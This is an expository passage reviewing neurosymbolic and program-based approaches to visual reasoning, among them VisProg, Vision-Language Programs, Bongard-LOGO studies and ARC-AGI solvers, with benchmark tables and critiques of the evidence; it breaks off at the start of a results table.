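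Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs*, describe how VisProg checks whether a photograph shows a plastic laptop or a plastic chair. The program looks roughly like this:

```
BOX0    = LOC(image=IMAGE, object='laptop')
IMAGE0  = CROP(image=IMAGE, box=BOX0)
ANSWER0 = VQA(image=IMAGE0, question='Is the laptop made of plastic?')
BOX1    = LOC(image=IMAGE, object='chair')
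IMAGE1  = CROP(image=IMAGE, box=BOX1)
ANSWER1 = VQA(image=IMAGE1, question='Is the chair made of plastic?')
ANSWER2 = EVAL('yes' if ANSWER0 == 'yes' or ANSWER1 == 'yes' else 'no')
RESULT(ANSWER2)
```

`LOC` calls an object detector, which returns a box around the laptop. `CROP` cuts out that part of the photograph, and `VQA` passes it to a vision-language model with a simpler question. The next three lines do the same for the chair. `EVAL` combines the two answers using ordinary logic, and `RESULT` returns the outcome.

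The correct answer was "yes", because the laptop was plastic. The vision-language model gave "no" a probability of 0.69 and "yes" only 0.30, so `ANSWER0` became "no" and the final answer was wrong. A bad box from `LOC`, two lines earlier, would also lead to a wrong answer. If `LOC` had boxed a wooden desk, the model would have received a picture with no laptop in it, and no later line checks for this error.

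Each line also passes on only its top choice, however close the alternatives are. In another of Wan and colleagues' examples, the question was what a large door was made of. The detector's confidence in its box was 0.11, and the vision-language model scored "glass" at 0.318 and "wood" at 0.317. The program answered "glass", but the door was wooden.

Their remedy resembles the Concept Learner's soft executor. It keeps the probabilities of several boxes and answers and combines them:

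```
P(answer) = Σ_k P(answer | crop k) × P(box k)
P(yes to "A or B") = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))
```

Suppose the laptop has a 0.30 chance of being plastic and the chair 0.35. The original program answers "no" for each and returns "no". The second formula gives 1 − 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.545, so the answer becomes "yes". Every step is now arithmetic, so a wrong final answer can also be used to train the detector and the vision-language model. With BLIP as the vision-language model, this training raised VisProg's accuracy on GQA from 51.0% to 54.7%. The training used up to 70,000 questions, so the system lost the advantage of needing only a few examples.

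Wan and colleagues checked 100 examples from each of three datasets by hand and traced most of VisProg's errors to the vision models rather than the programs, which were rarely wrong. Using a program still lowered accuracy for InternVL1.5, a small vision-language model, which answered 63.2% of GQA questions correctly by itself and only 56.3% as a component of VisProg. Cropping probably removes useful context, and every extra step is another chance to make a mistake.

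Programs did help when the task changed. Training InternVL1.5 on GQA without VisProg raised its accuracy on a different set of questions, about Open Images photographs, by 1.7 points. Training it inside VisProg raised its accuracy on those questions by 4.1 points, to 44.7%. The programs break different questions into similar small ones, such as what a person in a cropped picture is wearing.

### When the number of objects changes

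ViperGPT, which Dídac Surís and colleagues introduced in 2023, works like VisProg except that the language model writes ordinary Python. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (Chen, Vergari and Zhao, 2026) compared ViperGPT with fine-tuning, training a pretrained model further on examples of the task.

They used three tasks with synthetic images: adding two handwritten numbers, finding the exclusive-or of a row of handwritten bits, and checking whether all objects of the same shape have the same colour. For each task, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 10,000 images with three objects, or two three-digit numbers for addition. They then tested it on images with five and seven objects, or digits per number.

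Their own hybrid, VLC, prompts the same model to identify the digits or shapes in the image. It then passes the output to a Boolean circuit, a network of "and", "or" and "not" gates that applies the rule exactly. The last row of the table shows VLC's results with the model fine-tuned to list the objects.

| Accuracy with 3, 5 and 7 digits or objects | Addition | Exclusive-or | Shape and colour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
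| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, not fine-tuned | 27%, 7%, 2% | 72%, 50%, 50% | 65%, 62%, 67% |
| Fine-tuned on answers | 80%, 3%, 1% | 100%, 47%, 52% | 100%, 64%, 58% |
| ViperGPT | 20%, 2%, 0% | 86%, 45%, 43% | 97%, 91%, 85% |
| VLC, not fine-tuned | 55%, 58%, 52% | 97%, 73%, 60% | 96%, 90%, 92% |
| VLC, fine-tuned on objects | 86%, 68%, 53% | 100%, 91%, 84% | 100%, 99%, 97% |

A model fine-tuned on answers was almost perfect at exclusive-or with three bits but did no better than chance with five, even though the prompt stated the rule in plain English. It had learned to produce correct answers for three objects without learning a procedure that works for any number.

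ViperGPT's low scores on addition show how much the system depends on detection. GPT-4o wrote a correct program that began by running a detector to find every digit, but the detector failed to separate the digits, so the later steps used the wrong pieces. The program can also be wrong. An older language model, CodeLlama, wrote one that added up the individual digits, which gives 38 instead of 1,298 for 809 and 489. GPT-4o's program for exclusive-or was correct but combined exactly three values, so it would need rewriting for a longer row.

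The table makes VLC look slightly better on exclusive-or than it is. With seven bits, the untrained version read the whole row correctly in only 49% of images but gave the right answer in 60%, because two misread bits cancel out. The same property of exclusive-or produces reasoning shortcuts.

The two fine-tuned models also learned from different amounts of labeling. The fine-tuned version of VLC had a label for every object, or 60,000 digit labels for the addition task, while the ordinary model had 10,000 sums. VLC also has a circuit that someone built for each rule. Training on images with various numbers of objects might have helped the ordinary model considerably, since variety mattered more than quantity in several of the experiments on combinations. The study is good evidence that fine-tuning on answers can fail to teach a simple rule, but weaker evidence about photographs, or about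 larger models that can write out the digits and run code to add them.

Prism, another system in the comparison, used a language model instead of a circuit for reasoning. It did fairly well at addition, scoring 50%, 46% and 31%, but no better than chance at exclusive-or. Using a much larger language model improved its addition scores but hardly changed its exclusive-or scores.

### Finding a rule from twelve photographs

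VisProg and ViperGPT start from a question, whereas *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, CVPR 2026) starts from a few labelled images and looks for the rule that separates them. In one example, the positive photographs contain both a birthday cake and candles, and the negative photographs lack at least one of the two. A vision-language model proposed the rule "contains a candle or candles", which was also true of one of the negative photographs.

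Their method, Vision-Language Programs (VLP), uses the same kind of model only to describe the images. The model first proposes objects, properties and actions that might matter, such as "candles", "lit" and "blow". It then lists which of them are in each image. A conventional search tries short programs on these lists and keeps the one that sorts the labelled images most accurately:

```
(and (exists_object (get_objects IMG) birthday cake)
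     (exists_object (get_objects IMG) candles))
```

There are far too many possible programs to try in no particular order, so each word gets a weight:

```
weight = (positive images with it / all positive images)
         × (positive images with it / all images with it)
```

If candles appear in all six positive images and one negative image, their weight is 6/6 × 6/7 = 0.86. The search tries programs with highly weighted words first and, when two programs are equally accurate, picks the one with higher-weighted words.

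Each task had 12 or 20 labelled images. Wüst and colleagues tested five open vision-language models with and without VLP. Averaged over the five, the results were as follows, where guessing would give 50%:

| Dataset | Images | Model alone | With VLP | Change |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bongard-HOI | photographs | 64.3% | 72.9% | +8.7 |
| Bongard-OpenWorld | photographs | 63.0% | 64.2% | +1.2 |
| Bongard-RWR | photographs | 50.1% | 53.3% | +3.2 |
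| COCOLogic | photographs | 75.0% | 77.5% | +2.5 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | synthetic | 48.5% | 75.2% | +26.7 |

The average gain was about 27 points on synthetic scenes and 4 on photographs. Some models became less accurate on photographs, by up to 7.8 points. Wüst and colleagues suggest that CLEVR-Hans3 looks unfamiliar to the models. They found many labelling mistakes in Bongard-OpenWorld, which hurt a method designed to fit every label. The synthetic rules also combine several objects and properties, which suits a search over logical programs.

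When the number of labelled images rose from 20 to 100, accuracy improved with VLP, while the models alone stayed level or got worse. In one task, the positive images showed people carrying surfboards. With 20 images, the search chose the rule "someone is holding something", which fitted 96% of the examples. With 100, it found a more precise rule that included walking and a surfboard. Both methods use the same models, so the comparison holds pretraining constant and is among the fairer evidence for programs. But the models alone had to process all 100 images in one prompt, which small models do badly, and they were not fine-tuned on those images.

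Stronger models gained less from VLP. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored 78.5% on COCOLogic and 65.0% on CLEVR-Hans3. With VLP, a version that didn't reason at length scored 81.8% and 68.3%, and used about 85% fewer tokens on COCOLogic. Light reasoning with VLP gave 84.3% and 70.0%. These are single runs, and CLEVR-Hans3 has only three tasks, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. GPT-5 is also no longer among the strongest models.

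A person can inspect a program and correct it. InternVL3 often left out objects' sizes, so Wüst and colleagues added functions that query size, and accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 rose to 96%. With Qwen3-VL, they noticed that the search had picked up on misleading colours, and removing "red" and "gold" from the vocabulary raised accuracy by 13.3 points. Neither change needed new images, but both relied on someone who knew which properties mattered. VLP also can't yet handle tasks that involve spatial relations, such as counting the cubes to the left of a red sphere, because it has no separate record for each object.

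### Who writes the rules?

Someone still had to write VLP's functions and VLC's circuits. A language model may be able to do much of this too. Eiter, Higuera Ruiz and Oetsch (2026), in *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering*, used hybrids whose executor is a set of logical rules such as this one:

```
state(T+1,ID) :- filter_green(T), state(T,ID), has_color(ID,green).
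```

In words, if step T of the program keeps only green things, then a green object that is still a candidate at step T remains one at step T+1. The rule set for GQA has 60 rules, and the one for CLEVR has 72. Eiter and colleagues deleted every rule for one operation and asked a language model to write replacements. A solver ran each suggestion on a worked example, reported syntax errors and wrong answers to the model, and checked that earlier examples still worked.

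The checks were necessary because one suggested rule for verifying any property of an object required the object to be burnt, and so failed to give the right answer.

Each attempt could use up to ten examples, but one to four were typically enough. With Gemini 3 Pro, the repaired systems answered an average of 99.9% of GQA questions, 100% of CLEVR questions and 98.5% of questions about maps of imaginary transit networks. Smaller models were less reliable, and Llama 3 wrote no usable rules for several operations.

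These figures don't measure vision, because the solver received correct descriptions of every scene and question. The accuracy also covers all the test questions, including those that never used the missing operation. CLEVR and GQA are old public benchmarks, so the language models may have been trained on similar code. Eiter and colleagues partly addressed this concern by making up four operations that the GQA rules lacked, such as checking whether one object is between two others. GPT-4o wrote perfect rules for three of them and scored about 97% on the fourth.

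This weakens the objection that every new kind of question needs a programmer. The language model had dozens of hand-written rules to imitate, and a person had to describe the format of the scenes and questions, but adding an operation took only a few examples.

### Should anyone still train perception?

*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) argues that hybrids should get their symbols by prompting large pretrained models. It compares this approach with Scallop and ISED, two systems that train a perception network through a program, much as DeepProbLog does. The prompted models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

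Trained perception scored higher than prompting on three of five tasks, by 11 points at adding handwritten digits, 25 at handwritten arithmetic and 31 at identifying plants from their leaves. Prompting scored higher by 15 points on CLEVR and by 39 on a text task about family relationships. These scores alone are not enough to support their case, but Stein and colleagues also point out that the trained systems' lead generally shrinks as the prompted models get larger, and that the trained systems often got the right answer from the wrong symbols.

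In the leaf task, a program identifies a plant from its leaf's edge, shape and texture. One photograph showed a folded leaf that looked oblong. Gemini described it as oblong, which led to the wrong plant, while Scallop's network called it elliptical, which is correct for the species. When only the trained system identified a leaf correctly, human judges found its symbols right just 16% of the time. On CLEVR, the figure was 14%.

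Trained perception was also more sensitive to small changes in the images. Adding 3% random noise lowered its accuracy on handwritten arithmetic by 21 points, compared with 6 for prompting. On leaves, the drops were 11 points for trained perception and 6 for prompting.

As with other reasoning shortcuts, the wrong symbols matter mainly if an engineer wants to reuse them in another program. The trained network is still the better choice for naming plants in photographs that always look like the training set. Stein and colleagues accept that specialized fields with little pretraining data may need fine-tuning, and they think the main remaining problem is deciding which symbols and which program to use.

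### Searching satellite images

*Neurosymbolic Inference on Foundation Models for Remote Sensing Text-to-Image Retrieval* (Mezzi, Burghouts and Kruithof, 2025) describes RUNE, a system that finds satellite images matching descriptions such as "six planes aligned and an isolated roundabout". A language model translates the description into logic, guided by five sample translations. A detector then finds the objects in the images, and a program calculates how well they fit the description.

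To score an image for "a plane to the left of another plane", the program multiplies the detector's confidences in two planes together, then multiplies the result by 1 if the first plane is to the left of the second and by 0 if it isn't. Two planes in the right order with confidences of 0.90 and 0.85 score 0.765. The program does this for every pair of planes and uses the highest result as the image's score.

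Checking every combination quickly becomes impossible, as it did for systems that learn symbols from answers. A query for a bridge left of a storage tank, three ships in a row and two harbours close together involves seven objects, so an image with 100 detections has 100⁷ = 10¹⁴ possible assignments. RUNE splits the query into its three independent parts and considers only objects of the right type, which could leave 50 + 1,000 + 16 = 1,066 assignments.

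Mezzi and colleagues report that RUNE did better than vision-language models designed for satellite images, especially on complex queries. RUNE needed no training for retrieval, but its detector had learned from the labelled boxes in DOTA, a collection of aerial images that also supplied the test images. The other models learned from far more images, in one case a set of five million, but mostly with captions, which are less detailed labels than boxes.

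Exact rules can also be wrong. For example, RUNE translates "three ships aligned" as "A is left of B and B is left of C", but three ships at the corners of a triangle would usually pass that test too.

### Crop, zoom and measure

General-purpose models have since gained the ability to write and run code to solve problems. Stein and colleagues point to OpenAI's Code Interpreter and Google's Gemini code execution as examples. Such code can crop a photograph, enlarge part of it or measure it.

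A model that can look at the result of its own code has an important advantage over VisProg, which writes its whole program before running it. If the laptop isn't in the cropped picture, the model can crop again. It can also count small objects by marking them one at a time, or measure a distance in pixels instead of estimating it. However, Stein and colleagues show a 2025 example in which ChatGPT wrote faulty code for a CLEVR question, and they warn that such tools can do worse on complicated tasks than prompting alone.

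Both camps can cite this development in their favor. Advocates of hybrids long argued that networks should leave exact operations to a program, and the makers of the largest networks now agree. GPT-5's gains with VLP suggest that even a strong reasoning model could benefit from an outside search. But these general models learned to write programs from text and code, without being given a fixed list of objects and relations, and they use a program only when it seems helpful. This is much closer to what Sutton recommended than to NS-VQA. Program executors are still in use, but the hand-built vocabulary, which supplied much of the early hybrids' saving in data, has mostly disappeared from work on photographs.

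### The data behind a few examples

The small numbers of task examples are real, but they are only one of the counts that matter:

| System | Task examples | What people wrote | What came pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisProg | A few sample programs | The operations | GPT-3 and several vision models |
| VLC, not fine-tuned | 5 in the prompt | The complete rule | A vision-language model |
| VLP | 12 or 20 labelled images per rule | General functions and logical operators | A vision-language model |
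| Eiter and colleagues | Up to 10 per missing operation | All the other rules | A language model |
| RUNE | 5 sample translations | Lists of objects and relations | A language model and a detector trained on labelled aerial images |

VLC's vision-language model is the successor to Qwen2-VL, which was trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens. Compared with that, the difference between five examples and 10,000 is negligible. Anyone who claims that such a hybrid learns from less data than a pixel-level model has to explain why the pretraining data shouldn't count, especially since the pretrained part is usually a pixel-level model itself.

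A user with a new task can start from a model that is already pretrained and shared by thousands of other tasks, so they need to add only a dozen labelled photographs and perhaps an afternoon of writing rules. This is a real advantage, and the evidence for it is good, but that evidence doesn't show that symbols reduce the total amount of data needed to see and reason.

A plain vision-language model can also attempt a new task from a dozen examples, so only the difference in performance between the hybrid and the plain model can be attributed to the program. In the tests of VLP, that difference was large on synthetic scenes and small on most photographs.

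### Nineteen livers

Hand-written knowledge should be most valuable where large datasets don't exist, as is the case for many problems in medicine. *Knowledge-injection for small-cohort medical image learning* (Mertens, Pfister and Höhme, 2026), a workshop paper from the medical imaging conference MICCAI, tested this with MRI scans from only 19 patients. A small network predicted whether each patient had cirrhosis, severe scarring of the liver.

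They added clinical knowledge in three ways. They used it to choose the network's input measurements, instead of using radiomics, which automatically extracts many numerical features from a scan. They also turned clinical rules into penalties during training, and they trained the network on slightly altered inputs chosen using those rules.

The penalties come from a method called DL2, which converts a logical condition into a number that is zero when the condition holds. For example, the condition a ≤ b becomes max(a − b, 0). Suppose a rule required the network to give a probability of cirrhosis of at least 0.7 for a certain pattern of measurements. If the network gave 0.5, the penalty would be 0.2, and training would push the estimate up even without data from more patients.

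Choosing the measurements helped consistently, while the logical penalties and altered inputs added only small gains. Results varied widely between the groups of patients used for testing, which is hard to avoid with so few patients. If 19 patients were divided into five groups, each would have three or four, and one changed diagnosis would move a group's accuracy by 25 to 33 percentage points. Mertens and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and 19 patients are too few to support a much stronger claim.

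A larger study of the same disease used pretraining instead of rules. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can detect cirrhosis accurately on MRI* reports that a group in Bonn adapted a pretrained network using scans from 713 patients, 553 of whom had cirrhosis. The dataset is small for computer vision, but it has more than 37 times as many patients as the test of clinical rules. Running both methods on the same patients, first with 20 and then with several hundred, would show whether the rules still help once a pretrained network has enough scans.

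## Abstract visual puzzles given as images and as symbols

An abstract visual puzzle shows a few examples of a rule and asks the solver to apply it to a new case. Every puzzle has a different rule, so a solver can't prepare by practising one rule thousands of times. Researchers can pose many of these puzzles as pictures or as symbols that describe the pictures exactly. A model that fails on the pictures but succeeds on the symbols probably has trouble with representation. If it fails on both, it has trouble with reasoning too.

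### Bongard problems

Mikhail Bongard, a Soviet computer scientist, devised the best-known puzzles of this type in the 1960s. A Bongard problem has six drawings that follow a rule and six that don't, and the solver has to work out the rule. In an easy problem, the first six might all be triangles and the others quadrilaterals. Harder ones depend on symmetry, or on whether one shape contains another. Several of the photograph collections used to test Vision-Language Programs are based on these puzzles.

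Bongard-LOGO, released in 2020, has 12,000 problems generated by software. A short program in the style of LOGO, a language that steers a pen across a page, draws each picture. Every picture therefore comes with an exact symbolic description, much as every CLEVR image comes with its scene table. A program for a triangle would look like this:

```
line_normal_0.800-0.833
line_normal_0.800-0.833
line_normal_0.800-0.833
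```

Each line gives a stroke's style, its length and the turn that follows it. A turn of 0.5 means straight on. Subtracting 0.5 from the turn value and multiplying the result by 360 gives the angle in degrees, so 0.833 is a left turn of about 120 degrees.

The benchmark has three main types of problem. In free-form problems, the hidden rule is a particular sequence of strokes. Basic problems use combinations of shapes from a library, such as a trapezoid joined to a triangle, and a band of four arcs. Human-designed problems use shapes that people created and can depend on properties of the whole figure, such as symmetry.

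### Programs in place of pictures

*Symbolic Grounding Reveals Representational Bottlenecks in Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Vaishnav and Tammet, 2026) used 2,000 of these problems. For each problem, a model received six positive examples, six negative ones and a query, and had to decide which group the query belonged to, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash received all 13 as pictures. Twelve open language models received only the 13 drawing programs, or the same programs rewritten as English instructions ("draw a normal line of 0.300 units").

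| Input | Free-form | Basic | Human-designed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pictures (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 50.2% | 49.8% | 50.1% |
| Programs (average of 12 models) | 78.1% | 68.8% | 61.0% |
| English instructions (same 12) | 79.3% | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| Programs and the rule in words (same 12) | 79.3% | 70.0% | 61.1% |

Phi-4-Reasoning, a fairly small model from Microsoft, solved 96.2% of the free-form problems when given the programs. Vaishnav and Tammet conclude that representation is a key bottleneck, because language models can find many of the rules once they have an exact description of the drawings.

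The last row suggests that it isn't the only one. Here the models had a perfect description of every drawing and knew the rule, but still got 39% of the human-designed problems wrong. A drawing program records how the pen moved, so a model has to work out where all the lines end up to tell whether a figure is symmetrical. These models were evidently bad at that.

No system extracted the programs from the pictures, so Vaishnav and Tammet present their results as an upper bound. In their earlier work, a vision-language model described each picture in words and a language model reasoned over the descriptions. This worked well on photographs but poorly on Bongard-LOGO, where the exact geometry is hard to put into words.

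### Shuffling the puzzles

A language model might do well on the programs by noticing superficial patterns in the text, such as how often "zigzag" appears. Vaishnav and Tammet checked this in two ways with nine of the models. In one test, they randomly reassigned the 12 examples to the positive and negative groups. In the other, they left the examples alone and shuffled the order of the strokes in the query's program. The top row here averages the same nine models' scores on the unaltered problems:

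| Accuracy of nine models | Free-form | Basic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unaltered programs | 78.7% | 67.8% |
| Examples reassigned at random | 69.3% | 59.9% |
| Query's strokes shuffled | 57.5% | 64.1% |

Shuffling the query's strokes changes their order but not the number of each type, so the 21-point drop on free-form problems shows that the models were using the order, not just counting strokes.

The other test, which randomizes the groups, is harder to interpret. Random groups carry no information about which drawings follow the rule, so a model that relied on them should do little better than guess. Phi-4-Reasoning still got 86.8% of free-form problems right. Vaishnav and Tammet suggest that the shuffled groups may happen to support some other rule that fits the query. A simpler possibility is that the model didn't use the groups. Six of the 12 programs share a sequence of strokes, so a model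 could classify the query as positive whenever it contains that sequence. This strategy would still work with random groups but fail when the query's strokes were shuffled, and shuffling them did reduce Phi-4-Reasoning's accuracy to 52.6%. Matching sequences of text does use symbolic structure, but it's a much weaker ability than discovering a geometric rule.

### A different model for the pictures

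In the main comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash received only the pictures, and twelve other models received the programs. The 28-point gap on free-form problems could therefore be due to the input, the models or both.

In a closer comparison of four open models that accept images, the programs made almost no difference to average scores. In the condition that Vaishnav and Tammet's main table labels a visual baseline, the models averaged 62.6% on free-form, 57.1% on basic and 57.5% on human-designed problems. With programs for all 13 drawings and a picture of the query, they averaged 62.4%, 55.3% and 58.2%.

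This would be bad news for symbols, but the results for the individual models complicate it. LLaVA-Llama3, the weakest of the four, scored about 50% whatever it received. The other three also took the test with programs alone, and did better without the picture:

| Average of three models | Free-form | Basic | Human-designed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Programs and a picture of the query | 66.8% | 57.0% | 61.1% |
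| Programs alone | 75.2% | 65.9% | 63.8% |

The extra picture, or the longer prompt that came with it, seems to have lowered their accuracy. If LLaVA-Llama3 also scored 50% on the visual baseline, the other three averaged about 67%, 59% and 60% there. Programs alone would then score roughly 8, 6 and 4 points higher, compared with 28, 19 and 11 in the headline comparison.

Even this estimate may be wrong, because Vaishnav and Tammet describe the baseline inconsistently. They label it visual in their main table but refer to "symbolic-only baselines" for the same models in the appendix, and the prompt for the baseline mentions a single picture. The four models may never have seen all 13 drawings as pictures. They also did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is odd if they had the same input.

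Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from May 2025, and the study included no models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The 50% score on the pictures is therefore poor evidence about the frontier models of late 2026.

### The same model with and without a description

*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) avoids the problem of comparing different models by testing each vision-language model in two ways on abstract puzzles given as images. The model either answered directly from the images or first described them in writing and then reasoned from the text. It did significantly better with the two-stage method, mostly because it made fewer mistakes about what the images contained. When a weak model reasoned from a strong model's descriptions, it did almost as well as the strong model working alone. These findings are better evidence for a perceptual bottleneck than the Bongard-LOGO results, and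 they didn't require perfect symbols from outside.

*Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 700 problems from KiVA, a set of visual analogies inspired by tests for children. The system adds structured hints about what changed between the pictures. With the hints, Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 76.0% to 79.0%, GPT-4o from 35.1% to 42.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 30.7% to 51.0%. The gain was smallest for Gemini, which was already good at the task. The hints also used 2,400 to 3,100 extra tokens per problem, and some of the benefit may come from the extra computation.

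Newer models still misread pictures. *Thinking with Patterns* (Jian, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) separated perception from reasoning by supplying a planner that always finds a correct plan if it has a correct map. The model only had to fill in the map from an image. On FrozenLake, a grid of ice with holes to avoid, GPT-5.4 identified 93% of the squares correctly, and the resulting plans worked 85% of the time. On the more complicated scenes of Crafter, it identified 46% of the squares correctly, and none of the plans worked.

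The remedy was to crop out individual squares and check only those the planner needed. Together with a library of patterns learned from earlier puzzles, this raised the success rate on FrozenLake to 91% for GPT-5.4 and from 17.5% to 83% for Qwen3-VL, a large open model. The networks could recognize the squares one at a time, so the difficulty was in reading many at once.

### ARC, where the pictures arrive as numbers

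François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now also called ARC-AGI-1) in 2019. An ARC puzzle usually has two to four pairs of coloured grids. Each pair shows a grid before and after some transformation, and the solver has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell is one of ten colours. One wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong, though solvers usually get two attempts.

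In a simple example based on one from Das and colleagues, the rule is to fill any area enclosed by blue with yellow:

```
before               after
0 0 0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0 0 0
0 1 1 1 1 0 0        0 1 1 1 1 0 0
0 1 0 0 1 0 2        0 1 4 4 1 0 2
0 1 1 1 1 0 0        0 1 1 1 1 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0 0 0
```

Here 0 is the black background, 1 is blue, 2 is red and 4 is yellow. The puzzles are stored as these numbers, and most solvers read them directly, so the hardest parts of seeing are already done. There are no shadows, objects don't block each other from view as they do in photographs, and a blue cell is always exactly 1. NS-VQA needed thousands of labelled images to find the blocks in CLEVR's pictures, whereas a few lines of ordinary code can find most of the objects in an ARC grid.

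Das and colleagues' system does it like this. It takes the most common colour as the background, then groups all other cells that touch, including at corners:

```
cells (y, x) and (y', x') touch  if  |y − y'| ≤ 1 and |x − x'| ≤ 1
```

In the example, this gives a blue object of ten cells and a red object of one. An enclosed area is a group of background cells inside the object's bounding box that doesn't reach the edge of the box, such as the two zeros in the middle. But the grid doesn't mark which cells belong together, and a fixed rule can group them incorrectly. If the red cell touched a corner of the blue outline, the rule would merge them into one object. ARC's numbers are symbols for cells, and the solver still has to find symbols for objects and for the transformation.

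ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has harder puzzles that often combine several rules. Its designers removed puzzles that brute-force search could solve, and at least two people have solved each puzzle in its evaluation sets of 120, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmarks. This is why comparisons often give a human score of 100%. An average person solves fewer, and *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that ARC Prize's website also gives a human average of 60% but doesn't make clear which puzzles that figure covers.

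### Searching for a program

The transformation in an ARC puzzle is easy to see as a short program, so program search was an obvious approach. A purely symbolic system needs a set of operations and a way to search their combinations. The number of combinations grows very quickly, so hybrids use a neural network to suggest which ones to try.

Das and colleagues studied 100 training puzzles and wrote 22 operations by hand, such as "fill a cavity". After the system lists the objects, a language model looks at each example pair and proposes operations that might explain the change. It does this five times, and the system keeps proposals that recur across the examples and pass some checks. For the puzzle above, the hint might be "fill every enclosed area of the blue object with yellow". Grok-4, a large language model from xAI, then receives the puzzle and the hint and draws the answer. It makes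 several attempts, and the system takes a majority vote on each cell.

| Das and colleagues' system on ARC-AGI-2 | One attempt | Several attempts with voting |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grok-4 without hints | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Grok-4 with hints | 20.5% | 24.4% |

The hints added between five and seven points, more than voting did. However, the system used two other pretrained models, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, to produce the hints, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of symbols from the benefit of using more models. A competing system, ARC Lang Solver, had a language model write instructions in plain English, try them on the example pairs and revise the best ones. It used no list of objects or hand-written operations, and scored 26.6% in the same tests. Together, the two systems scored 30.8%, because they solved partly different puzzles. Das and colleagues' system did especially well on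 puzzles involving enclosed areas and symmetry, for which it had operations.

AlexNot is purely symbolic and contains no neural network. Its name plays on AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) describes how AlexNot searches for the program that best compresses a puzzle's examples. A good program is short and leaves few errors to correct. In the puzzle above, "Fill enclosed areas with yellow" compresses the examples better than "Colour these two cells yellow" because it explains every pair. The second program would need another list of cells for each new pair.

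AlexNot finds such programs by evolution, altering promising candidates and keeping the ones that score well. Hand-written pattern matchers provide ideas by detecting features such as movement or repeated shapes. AlexNot scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public set, or 16 of 120 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle at a cost of $0.000035.

Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions. NVARC fine-tuned a small pretrained language model on synthetic puzzles, then trained it further on each new puzzle's examples. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a winning score of 24%, at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle. The combination scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. Some of the difference may come from the puzzles, because Kaggle's running leaderboard and final ranking use different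 hidden sets. Still, AlexNot, which costs almost nothing to run, apparently found answers that the much more expensive NVARC had missed. Case and Danger present AlexNot as a demonstration of what symbols can add, and don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

### Treating the grid as a picture

Neural networks can also treat the grid as an image and learn to turn one image into another. Early attempts went badly. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers* (Li, 2024) found that a standard Vision Transformer failed to learn most ARC transformations, even when it had plenty of examples of each one. Adding each cell's two-dimensional position and information about objects improved the results, but the network still learned each puzzle separately and couldn't solve new ones.

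In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) got a Vision Transformer to solve new puzzles. They enlarged each grid by a random whole-number factor and placed it at a random position on a 64-by-64-pixel canvas. The network divides the canvas into two-by-two-pixel patches and predicts the colour of every pixel in the answer. A patch can cover parts of several cells, so there are over 10,000 possible patches instead of ten possible colours. This makes it harder for the network to memorize the training grids.

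The network first trains on many puzzles, with a learned vector that identifies each puzzle. Given a new puzzle, it trains further on that puzzle's examples, along with flipped, rotated and recoloured copies. This takes about 70 seconds on one graphics card. The network then solves the test grid from 510 positions and sizes, and a vote among the results decides the answer.

With only 18 million parameters, the model scored 54.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and a combination of several networks scored 60.4%, about the same as the average person. On ARC-AGI-2, the single model scored 8.3% and the combination scored 11.1%.

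The network has no symbols for objects or operations, but it has a good deal of built-in knowledge about space. Hu and colleagues removed these parts one at a time:

| Design | Accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---:|
| Cells as a one-dimensional sequence | 26.8% |
| With two-dimensional positions | 43.0% |
| With patches that can cover several cells | 45.4% |
| With random positions on the canvas | 48.3% |
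| With random sizes | 54.5% |

More than half of the final accuracy came from these assumptions, such as that a rule doesn't change when the grid moves or grows. They are weaker and more general than Das and colleagues' 22 operations because they apply to nearly any image.

The training data also contained human knowledge of the puzzles' rules. ARC-AGI-1 supplies 400 training puzzles with a few pairs each, but Hu and colleagues added 1,000 pairs per puzzle from RE-ARC, for a total of about 400,000. Michael Hodel wrote the programs that generate RE-ARC's pairs, which meant working out the rules of all 400 puzzles and expressing them in code. Without this stage, a network trained only on each new puzzle's own examples and their altered copies still scored 26.4%.

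Training from scratch can also be cheap. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a small transformer trained on the puzzles themselves in an hour and a half on one graphics card. The model receives each grid as a sequence, along with the position of every cell. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Its training data included the example pairs from the evaluation set, but not the test answers.

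### Frontier models and their own symbols

Large language models have since overtaken all of these systems. In Das and colleagues' comparison from 2025, the best general model, GPT-5 Pro, solved 18.3% of ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Results* lists these scores for November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
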